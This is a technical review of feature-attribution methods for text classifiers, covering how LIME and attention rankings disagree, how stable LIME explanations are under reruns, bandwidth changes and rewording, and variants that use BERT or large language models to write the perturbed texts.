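The effect grows with the length of the text. If two methods rank the same five words at the top of a 100-word review, in the same order, and rank the other 95 at random, τ will be about 0.10 on average. LIME and attention could therefore agree considerably about the top words for DistilBERT on IMDb, despite a correlation of only 0.13. This explanation doesn't work for SST-2, where sentences have about 20 words. Agreement on just the top two words would give an average τ of 0.19 there, which is higher than the measured values of 0.13 and 0.14.

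Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which was higher whenever they compared methods with different algorithms, but some values were still low. For DistilBERT on SST, switching to Pearson's only raised the agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, from 0.10 to 0.20. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation and report results similar to those with τ. Noise among unimportant words therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

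### Other causes of low overlap

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers convert the scores. LIME gives a repeated word a single score, so they have to combine the attention weights of its occurrences before comparing the two methods. Suppose "the" occurs four times with a weight of 0.04 each time, and "fresh" occurs once with 0.10. Adding the weights ranks "the" higher (0.16 to 0.10), but averaging them ranks "fresh" higher (0.10 to 0.04). Lai and colleagues averaged the LSTM's weights, but LIME removes all four occurrences together, so its score may be closer in meaning to the sum.

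Merging word pieces raises the same problem. Lai and colleagues added up the weights of a word's pieces in BERT, which favours long and rare words because they have more pieces. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) attribute LIME's near-zero or negative correlations with other methods, including attention, to its whole-word scores. This can't be the whole explanation in general, because Neely and colleagues still found low correlations when they had LIME mask single tokens so that both methods scored the same units.

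Whether LIME and attention agree also depends on how LIME's signs are treated. If LIME gives a word −0.40, the largest score in the text by size, the word comes first in a ranking by size but last in a ranking from positive to negative. Attention weights have no sign, so they can only match the ranking by size. Even when signs are ignored, the methods can disagree. In the sentiment example with "questionable" from Lopardo and colleagues, attention gave its largest weight to "popular", which neither LIME nor the gradient methods ranked first.

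LIME's limit on the number of words can also make a high τ impossible. If LIME scores ten words of a 100-word text and leaves the other 90 at zero, it gives no order for 4,005 of the 4,950 word pairs. Even if the attention weights ranked the other 945 pairs in the same order, τ would be only 0.19 unless the software corrects for ties. Jaccard similarity avoids this problem because it compares only the top words, but it depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

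The network itself also affects agreement. Jukić and colleagues trained networks to keep each word's hidden state close to its starting vector, which limits how much information the state takes in from other words. For DistilBERT on SST, this raised the average τ between gradient-based methods from 0.15 to 0.33, and the classifiers stayed about as accurate. Jukić and colleagues left out LIME because it needed too much computation, so it is unclear how much this training would improve LIME's agreement with attention.

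### More recent measurements

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods on a newer relative of BERT. The study multiplied attention weights by their gradients, so its results don't apply directly to displays of raw weights. The Jaccard similarity between LIME and this form of attention ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 and averaged 0.25, or about 8 shared tokens out of 20. LIME overlapped slightly more with SHAP (0.31) and about as much with a method that masks one token at a time (0.23).

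These averages come from only five abstracts, one per disease category, all of which the model had classified correctly. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more in categories where the model is more accurate, but five hand-picked texts are too few to establish this. They also don't report how much overlap to expect by chance. If an abstract had 200 different tokens, two random sets of 20 would share two on average, so an overlap of eight would be well above chance.

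The other recent evidence is less direct. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* reports weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of several tokens. For models that summarise news articles, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.1 between LIME and attention, compared with 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT.

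### What the disagreement proves

Because LIME and attention select few of the same words, a developer who replaces an attention heatmap with LIME will often see different words highlighted for the same prediction by the same classifier. The low overlap does not show which display is wrong.

*Order in the Court* argues that agreement between methods doesn't measure their quality unless the right ranking of words is known. If agreement did measure quality, most of the methods tested on DistilBERT would be bad, since at most one could be close to the ideal ranking. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, because a ranking captures only a small part of what a network does and several may be equally faithful. For example, if two words contradict each other in a pair of sentences, it isn't clear which is more important.

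Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained network has only one ranking of word importance for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This follows only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. In the one-layer classifier from Lopardo and colleagues, a large attention weight and a LIME score of zero can both be correct for the same token, because they measure different things. The two conflict when someone presents both as the token's importance for the label.

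*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to check whether two methods really disagree. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compare what the methods measure and which baseline they use. They should also estimate each method's sampling error by running it with more samples. They should report a real disagreement only if everything matches. Raw attention weights fail the first check because they aren't tied to the output for any particular label.

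Researchers need evidence from outside the two methods to find out which ranking is more faithful. *Order in the Court* recommends diagnostic tests. In their later paper, Neely and colleagues also suggest asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition, but that measures plausibility, not faithfulness. High agreement wouldn't show that the rankings are faithful either, because two methods can make the same mistake. *Order in the Court* cites a study by Camburu and colleagues in which both LIME and SHAP tended to rank a token that contributed nothing as the most important.

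## Experiments on the stability of LIME explanations

The comparisons of LIME with attention used one LIME ranking per text, but a second run on the same text can give a different ranking because LIME draws new random copies on every run. Its scores also depend on settings such as the bandwidth, and they can change when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning or the predicted label. Knab and colleagues note that a user who sees an explanation change may not know what caused it. The cause matters because drawing more copies reduces only the variation between runs.

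### New random samples

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, showed that LIME's explanations vary between runs on tabular breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on the same random forest prediction, with 1,000 perturbed copies per run, and recorded the five features it selected each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

Rankings change most easily when two scores are close. Suppose two words would score 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited copies, and using 5,000 copies gives each score an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weaker word would then rank higher in about 24% of runs. The errors shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of copies, so using 20,000 copies would halve them and reduce that share to about 8%.

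Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how LIME's explanations of text classifiers change with the number of altered copies it makes of the input text. They used BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers that judged the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, matched descriptions of symptoms to one of 21 diagnoses, or sorted short texts from a gender bias dataset into two classes. For each dataset, they varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the explanations with one made from 5,000 copies.

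| Dataset | Average length | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Gender bias texts | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |

The explanations of the long film reviews varied most, probably because LIME has to estimate many more coefficients from the same number of copies. The explanations of the 11-token texts were slightly less stable than those of the 29-token texts, so length is not the only factor. For film reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000, but further increases helped less and less. Burger and colleagues therefore think an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues, which used only 500 copies, greatly overestimated LIME's instability.

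These figures don't isolate the effect of the number of copies, because every comparison also involves a new random draw, and even two explanations with 5,000 copies each would differ somewhat. Burger and colleagues also used the version of LIME in the ELI5 software package, whose default surrogate is a logistic regression, so the exact percentages may not apply to the original LIME package. The figures also don't show where the instability comes from.

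### Different settings

Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. The score was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the display would colour "came" as supporting the label at the default of 0.25 but as counting against it at about 0.1.

A sign can change in this way even without sampling error. Suppose that in a long review, "good" raises the classifier's output by 0.6 if "not" is missing but lowers it by 0.2 if "not" is present. At a very small bandwidth, only copies missing one or two words get significant weight. Nearly all of these still contain "not", so "good" scores about −0.2. At a very large bandwidth, copies without "not" get as much weight as the rest, and the formula for word pairs from Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis gives "good" a score of $0.6-0.8\times0.5=+0.2$.

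Both scores are correct for their bandwidth, so more copies would only make each one more precise. The negative score describes the effect of removing "good" from the nearly complete review, while the positive score also covers short fragments of the review. A user has to decide which of these matters before choosing the bandwidth. Knab and colleagues list a variant called OptiLIME that searches for a bandwidth with a good balance between stability and fit, but it doesn't determine which score answers the user's question.

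LIME's explanations also depend on what replaces the removed features. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained image classifiers in *GLIME* using six different fills for the removed patches, including black, white and the patch's average colour. The average Jaccard similarity of the single most important patch stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies. For text, the equivalent choice is between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder.

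### Rewording that keeps the prediction

Burger and colleagues then replaced a few words with near-synonyms and ran LIME again. They left the most important words unchanged, because replacing those would obviously change the explanation, and accepted only rewordings that kept the predicted label. The main text gives the limit on replacements as 10% of the words, while the appendix gives 20%, with at least three replacements allowed in short texts.

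Burger and colleagues recorded how many of the original top words stayed at the top, counting the top five for film reviews, the top three for symptom descriptions and the top two for gender bias texts. The ranges in the table cover the three classifiers. "Rerun" means a new LIME run on the unchanged text. For the last column, they chose the replacements that changed the explanation most.

| Dataset | Rerun | Random replacements | Chosen replacements |
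|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Gender bias texts | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

For film reviews, an average of about 4.1 of the top five words remained after a rerun and about 3.7 after the chosen replacements. The measure of how far the top words moved roughly doubled, so their order changed more than which words were in the top five. In one description of a skin rash, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, although the patient had mentioned joint pain and the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

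The last column shows how much someone can change the top words on purpose, which is more than ordinary editing would change them. On the two datasets with longer texts, random replacements changed the top words only slightly more than rerunning LIME did. They had a larger effect on the gender bias texts, but three replacements in an 11-word text alter more than a quarter of it.

Burger and colleagues also tested 300 hateful tweets, and 78% of the top two words remained at the top. In one tweet that already contained "thinking", changing "think" to "thinking" moved "thinking" from fifth place to first. LIME normally scores all occurrences of a word together, so the higher score may partly reflect the second occurrence.

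It is also unclear how much of the change comes from LIME. The rewordings preserved the label but not necessarily the probability, and the classifier may depend on different words in the new text, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Many rewordings were also unnatural. By a standard measure, the altered gender bias texts were about twice as unpredictable as the originals for GPT-2, an older language model. An example in Burger, Walter and Le (2024), *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, turns "pain relievers" into "agony relievers", which a classifier could well treat differently.

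### Instability depends on the similarity measure

In their 2024 paper, Burger and colleagues asked how far the measured instability depends on the way researchers compare two rankings. One of their examples describes a patient with heartburn. The rewording changes one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and LIME gives these top words before and after:

| Rank | Original text | Score | Reworded text | Score |
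|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

The similarity of the two full rankings was 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another. The low value comes from what Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau, which counts the positions at which the two lists have exactly the same word. This is stricter than the Kendall's τ used in the earlier comparisons of LIME with attention. In the top six, only "heartburn" keeps its place. One new word near the top can push every later word down a place and bring the similarity close to zero, even if the order of those words does not change.

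The high value comes from a weighted Jaccard similarity, which counts shared words in proportion to their original scores. "Heartburn" appears in both lists and has over half of the six words' total score, so changes lower down the lists barely affect the similarity.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Burger and colleagues prefer, is a compromise. It calculates what share of the words the two lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

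$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

$A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the top $d$ words of the two lists. A smaller $p$ concentrates the weight on the first few ranks. In the heartburn example, the shares of common words for $d=1$ to $6$ are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. With $p=0.5$, their weighted sum is 0.74, and the sum over the full lists is 0.75.

To see how much the choice of similarity measure matters, Burger and colleagues tried to reword 50 texts for each measure so that the similarity of the explanations fell to a given threshold. They used only DistilBERT and the two datasets with shorter texts, because film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computation. In a later paper, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), Burger, Walter and colleagues recalculated the similarities, counting synonyms such as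 "vomit" and "puked" as partial matches. The table shows the share of symptom descriptions whose explanations fell to 50% similarity.

| Measure | Exact words only | Synonyms as partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall (same position) | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman (distance moved) | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

With the weighted Jaccard similarity, the share was 2%. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore report that nearly all of these explanations were unstable or that almost none were. Most of the instability under Jaccard and Spearman disappeared when synonyms counted as matches. This means that much of it came from the replaced words themselves, which can't appear in the new explanation, however stable LIME is, because they are no longer in the text.

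The synonym results may err in the other direction. They come from rewordings that had succeeded under the original measures, and a search aimed at the new measures might have found more damaging ones. Burger and colleagues also estimated synonymy from word vectors, which can give unrelated words some similarity. RBO with $p=0.5$ didn't change, so the top of the ranking did shift in about a quarter of the symptom descriptions.

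### More copies and automatic stopping

The simplest way to reduce variation between runs is to draw more copies. Burger and colleagues tested this on text and chose 4,500 copies for film reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for gender bias texts. The proven bound on the number of copies is far too large to guide this choice.

S-LIME chooses the number automatically. It adds features to the explanation one at a time, always taking the one most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. Before adding a feature, it checks whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a new run. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the estimated correlations of the top two candidates, $n$ is the number of copies and $s^2$ is the variance of the difference for a single copy, the leader passes if

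$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

For an accepted risk of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. The factor of 2 appears because both the current run and the imagined new run contain random error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies it would need and starts again. For example, if the gap with 1,000 copies is 0.8 times the square root, S-LIME needs about $1{,}000\times(1.645/0.8)^2\approx4{,}230$ copies.

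Two words with equal effects might never pass the test, so Zhou and colleagues recommend an upper limit on the number of copies. When S-LIME reaches the limit, it makes its selection without the test, and the user gets a ranking without evidence that the order would hold in another run. The test also covers only which features are selected and in what order, so a selected word's score can still vary. The test relies on the Lasso, which the LIME package no longer uses by default. Tan and colleagues add that S-LIME needs much more computation.

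### Priors and different sampling

Knab and colleagues describe BayLIME as a version of LIME that uses Bayesian linear regression and lets the user supply a prior estimate of each coefficient. The regression combines this estimate with the evidence from the copies. Suppose two runs without a prior would give a word scores of 0.10 and 0.30, and the user supplies a prior of 0.20 with the same weight as the copies. The scores become 0.15 and 0.25, which halves the difference between runs. A prior of 0.60 would also halve the difference, giving 0.35 and 0.45. But if the word's score with unlimited copies is 0.20, this prior would move both runs further from it. Priors make explanations more accurate only if the user has good information about the coefficients.

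GLIME changes how LIME draws the copies. Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability to copies whose weights are almost zero. In their formula, a copy with $m$ missing features has weight $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.25$, removing just one feature reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth. The penalty in the regression then outweighs the data from the copies and pushes all the scores towards zero, so small random differences decide the ranking.

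GLIME instead draws close copies more often and gives all copies equal weight. The version that matches LIME keeps each feature with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 0.73 at $\sigma=1$. Tan and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the same scores as the number of copies grows, but GLIME needs fewer copies to get close to them.

Most of their experiments used images, but they also explained DistilBERT's predictions for 100 IMDb reviews. They compared the top 20 words across random seeds, which determine the random copies the software draws. GLIME's top words overlapped more than LIME's at every bandwidth and number of copies they tried, and the difference was largest at small bandwidths. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's surrogate had an $R^2$ close to zero.

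Some of GLIME's stability at the smallest bandwidth, $\sigma=0.25$, may come from a lack of altered copies. At this setting, the formula gives each feature a chance of about one in nine million of being removed, so almost every copy would be identical to the original. A regression on identical copies returns the same scores each time, but those scores contain no information about the words. On images, with 1,024 copies, GLIME's average Jaccard similarity was 0.998 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.725 at $\sigma=1$.

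The weights that Tan and colleagues criticise also differ from LIME's default for text, which uses a kernel width of 0.25 on the scale of the cosine distance. With this default, a copy missing one of 30 words has a weight of 0.998, and the average weight is about 0.50. With 5,000 copies, the data easily outweigh the penalty. Text LIME also draws many close copies already. One copy in 30 is missing exactly one of the 30 words, whereas for an image with 30 patches, only one copy in 36 million is missing exactly one patch. GLIME may therefore help text LIME less at its default settings than the results at $\sigma=0.25$ suggest.

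Knab and colleagues list S-LIME, BayLIME and GLIME as suitable for text, tables and images. They caution that they couldn't confirm such claims for every method, because some have no public code. None of the three remedies is designed to choose the right bandwidth for the user's question or to protect against rewording.

### Repeatable output from a fixed seed

Users can also make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed. LIME then draws the same copies and returns the same scores each time, as long as the classifier and settings don't change. This helps users reproduce a published result or compare two classifiers on the same copies.

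A fixed seed does not reduce the sampling error. If one draw ranks the 0.09 word above the 0.10 word, that mistake will recur on every run with the same seed, and the user will no longer see the variation that would have revealed it. Someone could also try many seeds and publish the explanation they like best.

DLIME, another variant, removes randomness altogether by replacing the random copies with a cluster of similar examples from the training data. This makes its output repeatable, but it has a similar limitation. Tan and colleagues warn that it may not approximate the classifier well near the example being explained.

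### Attention under rerunning, rewording and retraining

A trained network gives the same attention weights every time it runs on the same input, provided that the software has switched off the random components used in training, so attention needs no equivalent of S-LIME. This repeatability doesn't make the weights a faithful explanation, just as fixing LIME's random seed doesn't make its explanations faithful.

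Rewording can change attention weights even for words that stay the same. In the earlier example, scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 gave three words weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Replacing the third word with one whose scaled dot product is 2 lowers the first word's weight to 0.42, although the first word's dot product hasn't changed. In BERT, the new word also changes the vectors of the other words through the earlier layers. Burger and colleagues didn't test attention on their reworded texts, so their results don't show whether attention is more or less stable than LIME.

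Retraining can also change the attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found on the diabetes texts. LIME depends only on the classifier's outputs, but networks that give the same outputs on complete texts may give different ones when words are removed, so retraining can change LIME's scores too.

### A check for a single explanation

A user can test a LIME explanation by running it with several different seeds and otherwise identical settings. Suppose five runs on a long film review give these scores:

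| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| acting | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| slow | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| plot | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| start | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The top three words by absolute weight always include "wonderful" and "acting", while "slow" takes third place in three runs and "plot" in two. The average Jaccard similarity between the top three words of two runs, over all ten pairs, is 0.70. The similarity is this low only because "slow" and "plot" nearly tie for third place, so the user can report them as about equally important.

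Overlap doesn't measure whether a word's sign is stable, so signs need a separate check. "Slow" is negative and "plot" is positive in all five runs, so their signs are reliable at this bandwidth. "Start" changes sign between runs, so it shouldn't be coloured as evidence for or against the label. If an important word changes sign, the user can quadruple the number of copies, which should halve the variation between runs. Repeating the check at half and double the bandwidth would also reveal words like "came".

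Finally, the user should check the surrogate's $R^2$, which the standard display omits. If $R^2$ is low, the word scores describe little of the classifier's behaviour on the copies, even if they are the same in every run. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a good fit at the original text, so the surrogate's prediction for that text is also worth comparing with the classifier's output. With 5,000 copies per run, the five runs require 25,000 classifier outputs.

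## Experiments on how the perturbed texts are written

Drawing more copies and using stabilised sampling methods both make LIME's scores more repeatable, but neither makes the copies read more naturally. If LIME removes "start", "acting" and "wonderful" from the review "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful", the classifier receives "Slow, but the is", which is unlike anything in its training data. The output may change because the three words are missing or because the classifier behaves erratically on broken text, but LIME's regression attributes the whole change to the missing words.

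*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing tokens with padding can make a comma look important. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977.

Broken text does not always lower the probability. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that removed the least important words one at a time for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained, and the classifier was as confident as before, although people were less accurate on these fragments than on the full texts. A user therefore can't correct LIME's scores by assuming that broken text always shifts the output in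 the same direction.

### Missing words and unfamiliar text

*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's copies of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar posts in the training data. With samples of 20 texts, a statistical test detected a difference for every post. With samples of 100, the classifier's outputs also differed for all but one post. This is unsurprising because the copies contain only words from a single post. The classifier also used only word counts, so broken grammar could not affect it. The tests show that the copies are unusual, but not that they mislead LIME.

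In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on altered texts. The tasks were sentiment (SST), inference between two sentences (e-SNLI) and questions about a paragraph (MultiRC). The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
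| LIME's random deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one word does little harm, so unnatural text is a much smaller problem for leave-one-out scores than for LIME. But the last row still mixes the effects of unnatural text and lost information, since a person might also misjudge a text that is missing half of its words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, came closer to separating them by removing the same random tokens in five ways, so that any difference in accuracy had to come from the removal method. They used ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers for each of the SNLI and SST-2 tasks, and removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens.

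The two best methods were inserting BERT's mask token and changing the network's attention mask so that the remaining tokens cannot draw on the removed ones. Deleting tokens and closing the gap, as LIME does by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. Setting the token vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. Accuracy is a poor guide to naturalness here, because an inserted word can change the correct label.

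Hase and colleagues then trained classifiers on both the complete texts and altered copies with the same labels. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore probably came from unfamiliar input, although the new classifiers may also have learned to guess better from few words.

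Their main objection to unfamiliar input, ahead of low accuracy, is that explanations based on it reflect more than what the classifier learned from its task data, which is what readers expect them to show. They imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in this training, so the output depends largely on BERT's earlier training and on random starting values.

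Hase and colleagues recommend both the special training and a suitable way of removing tokens. The training produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help to explain one already in use. The attention mask requires access to the network, so LIME loses one of its advantages over attention. A mask token needs less access, but the classifier has to recognise it.

### Correcting the outputs or removing whole phrases

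Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier or the altered texts. Their method, MCal, replaces the classifier's raw label scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. It learns $W$ and $b$ from pairs of complete and altered inputs, so that the corrected label for the altered input matches the original label for the complete one. For example, if missing words generally shift a classifier's scores towards "negative", the correction shifts them back.

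Sridhar and colleagues measure the problem by how much the shares of predicted labels change when features are missing. For text, they tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with a placeholder much like LIME's. Separate corrections for each proportion of missing words worked better than a single correction. However, their evidence that MCal improves LIME's explanations comes from brain scans.

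The measure can also count correct behaviour as bias. A hate speech classifier should label more posts harmless when the slurs are missing, but MCal would be trained to undo this shift. MCal applies the same correction to all texts with the same proportion of missing words, which limits how much of a particular word's effect it can hide.

Another option is to remove whole phrases. If "not good" is a single unit, LIME can give it one negative score and never produces a copy with only one of the two words. *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò, 2025) presents a variant of LIME with an extension that uses groups of words. The variant is also called S-LIME but is unrelated to the method of Zhou and colleagues. Using phrases leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but a phrase's score doesn't show which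 of its words mattered, and removing phrases still leaves gaps in the text.

### Replacements from a masked language model

BERT's original training taught it to guess hidden words, so it can also suggest words to fill the gaps. Kim and colleagues hide one token at a time and average the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{w}p(y\mid x_{-i},w)\,p(w\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for the word $w$ in the gap, and $p(y\mid x_{-i},w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ inserted. The token's score is the difference in log-odds between the original output and this average. On SST-2, words annotators considered neutral had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced the word.

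Kim and colleagues also reported that replacing their highest-scored words lowered the classifier's output faster than replacing those chosen by the older methods. But BERT supplied the replacements in this test too. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, Kim's method came last, behind three leave-one-out versions. An explanation method tends to do better on a test that alters texts in the same way it does.

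The formula itself also gives scores near zero to words that BERT predicts with high confidence. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The average therefore consists almost entirely of the original output and can't differ from it by more than 0.021, even if "stepping" decides the label. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, such words still had scores near zero. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the tokens in SST and 65% in MultiRC.

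Pham and colleagues then used BERT to fill all the gaps in LIME's copies, taking only its first guess for each. To test the result, they removed the highest-scored words from the texts, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the removed words carried more information about the label. With 20% of the words deleted, accuracy was 75.3% for ordinary LIME and 72.2% for the BERT version. The BERT version also did better at 10% and 30%, and when the words were replaced by BERT rather than deleted.

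However, natural copies did not bring the scores closer to human judgement. On SST, agreement with the words annotators had marked was slightly lower with BERT's replacements, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568. Training BERT further on film reviews made no difference.

This version of LIME probably still underestimates the effect of predictable words, though Pham and colleagues don't test this. Suppose a word adds 0.5 to the output, and BERT puts it back in 40% of the copies that LIME records as lacking it. The average output of those copies then falls by only 0.3.

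### LLiMe's paraphrases and LIME-LLM's filled gaps

Large language models can write whole texts instead of filling gaps. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate variations that may contain words not in the original text. The classifier's outputs guide the generation so that the variations cover every label. With ordinary LIME, all the fragments of a strongly negative review might be classified as negative, which would show little about what separates the labels. LLiMe also returns the edits that would influence the prediction most.

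Free rewriting makes it harder to assign credit to single words. If "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful" becomes "The cast can't save this tedious film", nearly every word has changed, so a regression can't separate the effects of the individual changes.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the text natural while controlling what changes. For each copy, it first marks every word 1 or 0, as LIME does. A language model must then keep the words marked 1 exactly as they are and write something new in place of the masked words, which are marked 0. In half of the copies, the language model tries to preserve the predicted label. If "Slow" and "wonderful" are masked in "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful", it might write "Strong start, but the acting is superb". In the other half, it tries to change the label, as in "Good start, but the acting is dreadful". The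 prompt for this half forbids synonyms for important masked words, because language models tend to choose a fluent synonym that leaves the label unchanged.

The classifier then labels the copies, and LIME-LLM fits a linear model, weighting each copy by the average of two measures of its similarity to the original. One measure is based on shared words and the other on sentence vectors.

Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 texts that BERT-base classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film review sentences from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 copies of each text.

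They compared the word scores with human rationales using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen word from the rationale has a higher score than a randomly chosen word outside it. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
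| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three collections, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 was only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more on the top of the ranking. On that measure, Integrated Gradients did better on SST-2 (0.483 to 0.425) and slightly better on HateXplain (0.491 to 0.485).

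The ROC-AUC also depends on which language model writes the copies. With GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 and 0.659.

LIME-LLM needs only one request to the language model per text, and the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe took 11 hours and 3,550 requests. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked them. Its HateXplain score may therefore be based on about seven posts.

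### Whether LIME-LLM is more faithful

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as improvements in fidelity, but agreement with human rationales measures plausibility, even for correctly classified texts. Fidelity and plausibility can diverge. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, natural copies helped in the retraining test, but agreement with people fell slightly.

LIME-LLM may also build part of the human answer into its method, because it preferentially masks words that already have a high "prior attribution", such as strong sentiment words. In the earlier example, the classifier labels a review negative because of "sequel". If every copy masks "boring" and keeps "sequel", the regression can't give "sequel" a score of its own. The classifier's output still affects the result, since "boring" will score close to zero if replacing it changes nothing. But with 20 copies and sentences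 of about 20 words, the data can barely determine one coefficient per word, even if the masks are well spread. The regression's penalty will tend to pull the scores of rarely masked words towards zero.

The human rationales for SST-2 and CoLA may not be fully independent of language models either. The main text describes two people labelling the test texts independently, but the appendix describes them verifying rationales that a language model had drafted. If the drafts came from an earlier Claude model, as the appendix suggests, part of the agreement may be between two Claude models. This concern doesn't apply to HateXplain, where the rationales came from crowdworkers and LIME-LLM also led.

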